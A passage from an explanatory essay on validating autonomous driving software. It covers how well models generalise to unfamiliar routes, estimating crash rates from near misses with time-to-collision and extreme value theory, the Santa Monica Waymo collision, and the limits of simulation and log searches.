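| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |

Across all seven models, the correlation between scores on familiar and unfamiliar routes is about 0.96, which looks like another case of accuracy on the line. Among the best four it is only about 0.2. Four models are too few to show that the relation disappears among the best systems, but scores on familiar routes would be little help to a company choosing between them. PlanT 2.0 scored best on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on unfamiliar ones, although the simulator gave it the exact positions of objects.

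*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal on long routes. On Bench2Drive, which uses short simulated routes, HiP-AD succeeded slightly more often than TransFuser++, at 69% compared with 67%. On the much longer routes of Longest6 v2, HiP-AD had a driving score of 7 and TransFuser++ had 23. The paper's own system did best on both benchmarks, so part of the ranking held. But a long route is not an unusual situation, and it still produced a large gap between two models that had performed about equally on short routes.

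In *Fail2Drive*, strange-looking objects often caused less trouble than ordinary objects that called for an unusual response. The four best models lost about 7% of their combined score on average when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual. They lost about 54% when they needed a kind of behaviour they had rarely seen, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people on foot.

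All four systems drove almost perfectly on the familiar version of one route and scored zero when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls carried a full-size photo of a road, meant to deceive the systems. Real obstructions caused trouble too. When lorries, vans or hay bales blocked every lane, TransFuser++ sometimes detected the vehicle correctly and still planned to drive at full speed. On the familiar routes, the systems had made almost no errors from which these failures could have been predicted.

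PlanT 2.0's small errors might have helped predict a large one. The model swerved needlessly around a mailbox on the centre line and around a construction site in the next lane. When a construction site blocked its own lane but had a warning sign and no cones, the model's score fell from 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to respond to cones and things placed like cones, rather than to whether the road was clear. If they are right, the needless swerves and the failure to avoid the site had the same cause.

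Whether a crash into that site would count as a magnified version of the swerves depends on the repair. If engineers had responded to the swerves by teaching the model to ignore mailboxes, it would have been just as likely to hit the site. Teaching it to recognise free space might have prevented both the swerves and the crash. Phantom braking is hard to classify for the same reason.

When the models were unsure, they usually kept following the lane instead of stopping. Remote assistance helps only if the car detects an unfamiliar situation, and better accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that their ability to flag unfamiliar images improved as accuracy on familiar images rose to about 76%, then got worse as accuracy rose further. These were ordinary photos, so the turning point may not apply to driving, but the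 result is a reason to test this ability separately from accuracy.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who cites the straight line as evidence about crashes may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Better models do better on average on unfamiliar data.
2. One model's errors on unfamiliar data resemble its errors on familiar data.
3. A model's worst errors can be forecast from its small ones.

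The line supports only the claim about better models. Each point shows two averages for one model, so models with very different errors can share a point. Suppose two networks are each wrong in 10 of 1,000 familiar scenes and 120 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The first misses people partly hidden by parked cars, and does so more often in the new city because more cars park there. The second misreads distant signs at home and misses people carrying umbrellas in the new city. Fixing the familiar errors would prevent most of the first network's unfamiliar errors but almost none of the second's.

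Like the average tracking scores discussed with the Tempe crash, these averages do not measure how harmful the errors are. The network would have the same position on the line whether none of its 120 errors on unfamiliar data were dangerous or 50 were.

Some evidence suggests that errors on unfamiliar data resemble errors on familiar data. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) grouped images by how confusing they were for a network and measured its accuracy in each group. It then predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data by changing only the sizes of the groups. For example, a network might be right on 99% of easy images, 90% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones. If the mix changes from 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard to 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard, its overall accuracy falls from about 95% to 82%, even though its accuracy in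 each group stays the same.

This accounted for much of the drop in accuracy, which fits the magnification thesis because the new place would mainly contain more of what was already difficult. But two images can be equally confusing for unrelated reasons, and the method doesn't account for losses caused by misleading associations, like the one *Fail2Drive* exposed when removing a few cones took a score from 100 to 0.

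Researchers could test this directly by repairing one kind of familiar error and checking which unfamiliar errors disappear. They could retrain a network on familiar scenes with partly hidden pedestrians, using no data from the new city, and retrain a second copy on the same number of randomly chosen familiar scenes. Both copies would probably improve in the new city, since better models usually do. The errors share a mechanism if the first copy misses far fewer hidden pedestrians there than the second. PlanT 2.0 would be a good subject. Engineers could train it not to swerve for construction sites in the next lane, then test it on sites in its own lane that have no cones.

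Forecasting the worst errors requires a different experiment, because small errors could predict severe ones without sharing a cause with them. A careless developer might produce software with many small faults and many dangerous ones with unrelated causes. Counting the small faults would then help forecast crashes, even though fixing those faults would not prevent any crashes.

To test such a forecast, researchers would record the small errors that many versions of driving software make on familiar routes, such as drifting off the intended path or braking late. They would then predict how many collisions each version would have in a set of unfamiliar scenarios before running them. They would also have to control for overall quality, because the forecast might succeed only because worse software makes more errors of every kind. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does something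 similar for language models. It removes the part of each model's performance on unfamiliar data that its performance on familiar data predicts, then checks whether what remains on one unfamiliar test correlates with what remains on another.

The experiment would need many scenes. If a version collides in one of every 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, a test of 10,000 scenes would produce about ten collisions, give or take three by chance, so two versions whose true rates differed by 30% would be hard to tell apart. A simulator can run a million scenes, which would produce about 1,000 collisions, give or take 32, and that is enough to distinguish the two versions.

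## Estimating severe crashes from near misses

A simulator can run a million scenes to count collisions, but a company can't wait for enough deaths on real roads to measure how often its cars kill someone. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without one. A fleet with exactly that crash rate would still have an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. The test would take nearly three years at the 2 million miles a week that Waymo's cars drove in late 2025. Åsljung (2022) points out in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that repeating such a long test before every software release isn't practical. Engineers therefore try to estimate the crash rate from near misses, which are much more common.

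### Time-to-collision

To count near misses, engineers need to measure how close each encounter came to a crash. They usually use the lowest time-to-collision during the encounter. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) defines time-to-collision as the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocity. On a straight road, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour, 20 metres behind a stopped van, has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds.

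At junctions, where paths cross, researchers use a two-dimensional version of time-to-collision. They draw a rectangle round each vehicle, measure the gap between the rectangles along the direction of relative motion, and divide by the relative speed. If the rectangles would miss each other, even by a few centimetres, the time-to-collision is infinite. It is also infinite for a child standing between parked cars, until she moves towards an approaching car's path.

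Time-to-collision also ignores how hard a crash is to avoid. To avoid hitting something ahead that is stationary or moving steadily, a car with closing speed *v* must brake at

*v* / (2 × time-to-collision).

With 1.5 seconds to collision, a car closing at 5 metres per second must brake at 1.7 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, which is gentle. At 20 metres per second it must brake at 6.7, close to an emergency stop. The brake threat number captures this difference by dividing the braking required by the most the car can manage. If the limit is 7 metres per second squared, the two encounters score 0.24 and 0.95. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

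### From close encounters to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. It can estimate, for example, how often floods will top a sea wall that none has yet reached. For crashes, the method has five steps.

1. Find the lowest time-to-collision in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters that fell below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and note how far below it each one went.
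3. Fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to these shortfalls.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance of a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds, which means a time-to-collision of zero, or contact.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of close encounters in a year.

Under the fitted curve, the chance that a shortfall exceeds *y* is

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale, *σ*, describes how widely the shortfalls are spread. The shape, *ξ*, determines how quickly the most extreme ones die away. If the shape is negative, the curve ends at a largest possible shortfall of *σ*/|*ξ*|. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds, the chance that a close encounter becomes a crash is

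(1 + 1.5*ξ*/0.4)^(−1/*ξ*).

| Shape (*ξ*) | Chance that a close encounter becomes a crash | Crashes per 1,000 close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 2.4% | 24 |
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 9 |
| −0.2 | 0.1% | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row the curve ends at a shortfall of 1.33 seconds, so the model treats a crash as impossible.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter *ξ*, which is hard to measure. With *k* close encounters, its standard error is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√*k*. If the true shape is −0.1 and the company has 100 close encounters, the standard error is 0.09. The fitted shape could then easily be 0 or −0.2, and the crash rates predicted from those values differ by a factor of 24. With 1,000 encounters, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which narrows the likely range of the predicted crash rate to between 0.6% and 1.3%, if the scale is known.

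A strict threshold leaves few encounters to fit, while a loose one includes ordinary driving, such as routine stops behind a queue, that may have little to do with crashes. Engineers usually try several thresholds and look for a range over which the fitted shape stays steady.

### Crashes without near misses

Extrapolating from near misses to severe crashes works only if the crashes are the extreme end of the same distribution. The method therefore assumes that the worst failures are larger versions of minor ones. The estimate omits crashes caused by any mechanism that doesn't produce near misses first.

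Suppose a fleet has 1,000 close encounters a year, with the scale above and a shape of −0.2. The method predicts one crash a year. Now suppose an unrelated fault causes one more crash a year, without any close encounters beforehand. The true rate is two, but the prediction is still one, and the curve fits the data just as well. If the ordinary crash is usually a scrape and the crash caused by the fault usually injures someone badly, the estimate misses most of the severe harm. The fault that made Cruise's robotaxi drag a pedestrian was probably of this kind, since it affected what the car did after contact.

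Near misses can also go unrecorded because the software that fails to detect a person also keeps the record. If a car passes close to a person it hasn't detected, that person is missing from its data. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary and outside the car's path, so a time-to-collision based on those estimates would have been infinite. If she had walked slightly faster and the car had just missed her, a search for low times-to-collision might not have found the near miss. Åsljung notes that checking for missed objects would require a dependable reference sensor system or something similar. A company could also have people label the video or run a larger network over it afterwards, but both cost more than searching numbers the car has already calculated.

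### Checks against recorded crashes

The best-known check of the method on driving data used human drivers. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) estimated a collision rate from 250,000 kilometres of test driving and found it reasonable compared with rear-end crash statistics. They used a measure related to the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable. In Åsljung's other comparisons, such measures worked better than time-to-collision.

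The data allowed two ways of fitting the curve, which led to different conclusions. When the researchers fitted it to only a few of the most extreme encounters, the drivers appeared much safer than average. Åsljung's explanation, that they were trained test drivers, is plausible. But the check was loose, because the crash statistics came from the wider driving population and a result somewhat below the average could count as a success. The thesis also covers only collisions between vehicles, so it doesn't show that the method works for pedestrians.

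In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used close encounters in simulated traffic to predict crashes at five junctions in Leeds. A neural network that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the simulated traffic. The researchers simulated an hour at each junction five times and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023, which contain 17 crashes in all.

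Fitting a curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results put all five predictions within the 95% confidence interval for the junction's real crash rate. At the junction with the most crashes, the prediction was 4.25 a year and the police had recorded 2.67. But pooling the five hours before fitting left only three predictions within the interval. At one junction, where the police had recorded one crash a year, the prediction dropped from 1.79 a year to 0.01, although the simulated encounters were the same.

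Predictions could also fall within the intervals easily because there were so few crashes. One junction had a single crash in three years, which gave an interval of 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. Any prediction in that range, which spans a factor of nearly 200, would have counted as correct.

Liu and colleagues also simulated cars that followed hand-written rules. These cars drove so regularly that their times-to-collision had gaps and several separate peaks, and every resulting crash prediction was either zero or invalid. The researchers think this may be because they used default settings instead of adjusting the rules to each junction.

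An automated car that nearly always keeps a set margin could cause a similar problem. Its close encounters would stop abruptly at that margin, and so would the fitted curve. The predicted crash rate would then be near zero, even though the car could still hit something it failed to detect. Human driving may suit the method better because people's attention and margins vary more smoothly.

Studies that use data from automated vehicles are more recent and have not settled the matter. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied brake threat numbers to field data from Volvo cars. They estimated the average time between failures, with confidence intervals, but their abstract reports no observed collisions for comparison. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* reviews work by other researchers,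 who calculated times-to-collision from automated vehicles' sensor data in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and used them to estimate crash risk on six road networks. That risk is a different quantity from the crash rate of vehicles running one company's software.

No company or researcher appears to have published the most useful check, which would compare the crashes predicted from a driverless fleet's near misses with the crashes the fleet later had while running the same software. An operator with enough mileage could do this if it recorded the prediction in advance and counted only crashes to which its software's driving contributed.

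Even a correct prediction of crashes overall might be little help in estimating severe ones. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) modelled injuries in crashes involving automated driving systems. Whether a crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other exposed road user mainly separated minor injuries from none, while moderate or worse injuries were more sensitive to the speed limit and the type of road. So the factors behind severe injuries were not simply stronger versions of those behind minor ones. The influence of the speed limit does fit the idea that the worst failures are larger versions of minor ones, but the model doesn't identify what went wrong in the driving systems.

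### The Santa Monica collision

Near misses should be most informative about crashes like one in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo coming the other way hit her. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

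Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Using a model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has about five times the energy of one at 6.

The outcome depended on when the car began to brake, to within a few tenths of a second. The estimates below start from the assumption that the car braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared and hit her at 6 miles per hour, and then vary only when it began to brake.

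| When braking began | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds earlier | No contact |
| As happened | 6 mph |
| 0.1 seconds later | 9 mph |
| 0.2 seconds later | 12 mph |
| 0.3 seconds later | 14 mph |
| 0.5 seconds later | 17 mph |

Estimating severe crashes from near misses assumes that near misses, minor injuries and more serious crashes all lie on one smooth scale. If Waymo's cars often stop just short of children who run into the road, the distribution of those stops should help predict how often the cars will hit a child, and how hard. On this assumption, Waymo's car and Waymo's model of a human driver differ by about 0.3 seconds of braking.

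The comparison is Waymo's own and leaves out the car's speed when the girl appeared. Waymo doesn't name the model of a human driver it used. Its established model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, and Waymo explains that this model is given the automated car's behaviour before the conflict. Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD, that June, which is also for assessing how well its cars avoid collisions. If Waymo used NIEON here, the simulated human was also travelling at 17 miles per hour when the girl appeared. The result would then show that the car braked better than an attentive person at that speed, but not whether an attentive person would have been driving more slowly.

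The speed limit at the crash site was 25 miles per hour, but a 15 mile-per-hour school zone had ended only about 40 feet before it. If the car had still been traveling at 15 when the girl appeared at the same distance ahead, it would have stopped before reaching her, assuming the same reaction time and steady braking. This result holds for any braking rate, but the calculation is rough because it ignores how far she would have run in the extra time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

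Waymo's logs may contain earlier cases of its cars passing school queues at similar speeds and stopping only just in time. If engineers had reason to slow the cars down because of those cases, and driving slower would have prevented this collision, then the collision was a magnified version of a failure already in the company's logs. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have published such cases, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

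### What simulation can add

Simulation lets engineers test for the crashes that worry them without waiting for near misses. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes how Waymo tests its software in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. Waymo compares the results with those of its model of an attentive human driver. The number of possible scenarios may be infinite, according to the paper, so the results depend partly on which ones Waymo chooses.

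Engineers can also search for failures instead of choosing every test by hand. Åsljung studied subset simulation, a method that starts with random versions of a scenario, keeps those that came closest to a collision, and generates new versions from them. It repeats this until many of the runs end in collisions. If a tenth of the runs pass each of six stages, the chance of a collision is one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each stage, the search takes about 6,000 runs, while random testing would need about 100 million to produce 100 collisions.

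Åsljung used near misses to estimate how often a cruise-control system would fail when other vehicles cut in ahead. Every measure of closeness to a collision gave an estimate fairly near the true failure rate, and those based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable did slightly better. But the test covered only one simple function in one kind of scenario, where a slightly later or tighter cut-in usually brings the car slightly nearer to a crash.

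Learned software may fail more abruptly, as PlanT 2.0 did in *Fail2Drive* when a construction site had no cones. A search that follows gradually shrinking gaps could miss such a failure, because scenes that are only slightly different may look safe. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, notes that scenario testing often assumes behaviour changes smoothly between tested cases, but that this assumption doesn't generally hold.

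Simulated crashes may be unrealistic even when simulated near misses are realistic. In the Leeds study, the learned traffic model produced useful close encounters, but extrapolating directly from its crashes gave an estimate of 47,304 crashes a year at the junction where the police had recorded 2.67. The training data contained many near misses but few or no crashes, so the network had little data on how people crash. Simulation also misses any events in the heavy tail that nobody has thought of.

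### What searches of internal logs can add

Engineers can use a company's internal logs to find near misses inside the software, even when nothing came close to the car. Suppose the software wrongly predicts a collision once every 1,000 miles, and one in 500 of these predictions leads to needless braking. The car then brakes needlessly once every 500,000 miles. Wrong predictions are common, so engineers can measure their rate quickly and estimate separately how often one leads to braking. The 2025 review describes this approach for automatic emergency braking, along with versions of extreme value analysis that measure how close the software came to intervening wrongly.

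The same idea could help with mechanisms that produce no close encounters. For the Tempe crash, engineers could have searched for pedestrians whose labels changed repeatedly, including those who were never in danger. For the San Francisco dragging, they could have searched for every contact in which the software misjudged the point of impact. To search for a mechanism directly, though, somebody would first have to know what to look for, as the investigators of the Mountain View crash did.

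Companies can also replay old recordings through new software to check whether it would have made an earlier near miss worse. According to the review, changing sensors can make old recordings unsuitable, and even small software changes can alter behaviour enough to make earlier estimates unreliable. For example, the rate at which wrong predictions lead to braking may no longer apply after an update.

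After release, a company could monitor near misses continuously and stop the service if the predicted crash rate rose too high. In a simulated field test, Åsljung found that this method stopped unsafe software much sooner than waiting for failures. Monitoring would be most useful for faults that make close encounters more common, such as an update that delays braking. It would give no warning of a fault in software that the fleet has hardly used, such as the response to a person under the car.

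Åsljung recommends supplementing the statistics with directed track tests for cases too rare to appear in them often enough. Engineers choose a dangerous situation and repeat it with a real car, even if no car in the fleet has encountered it. They could therefore learn more about the dragging in San Francisco from a few tests with a dummy under the car than from millions of miles without a collision.
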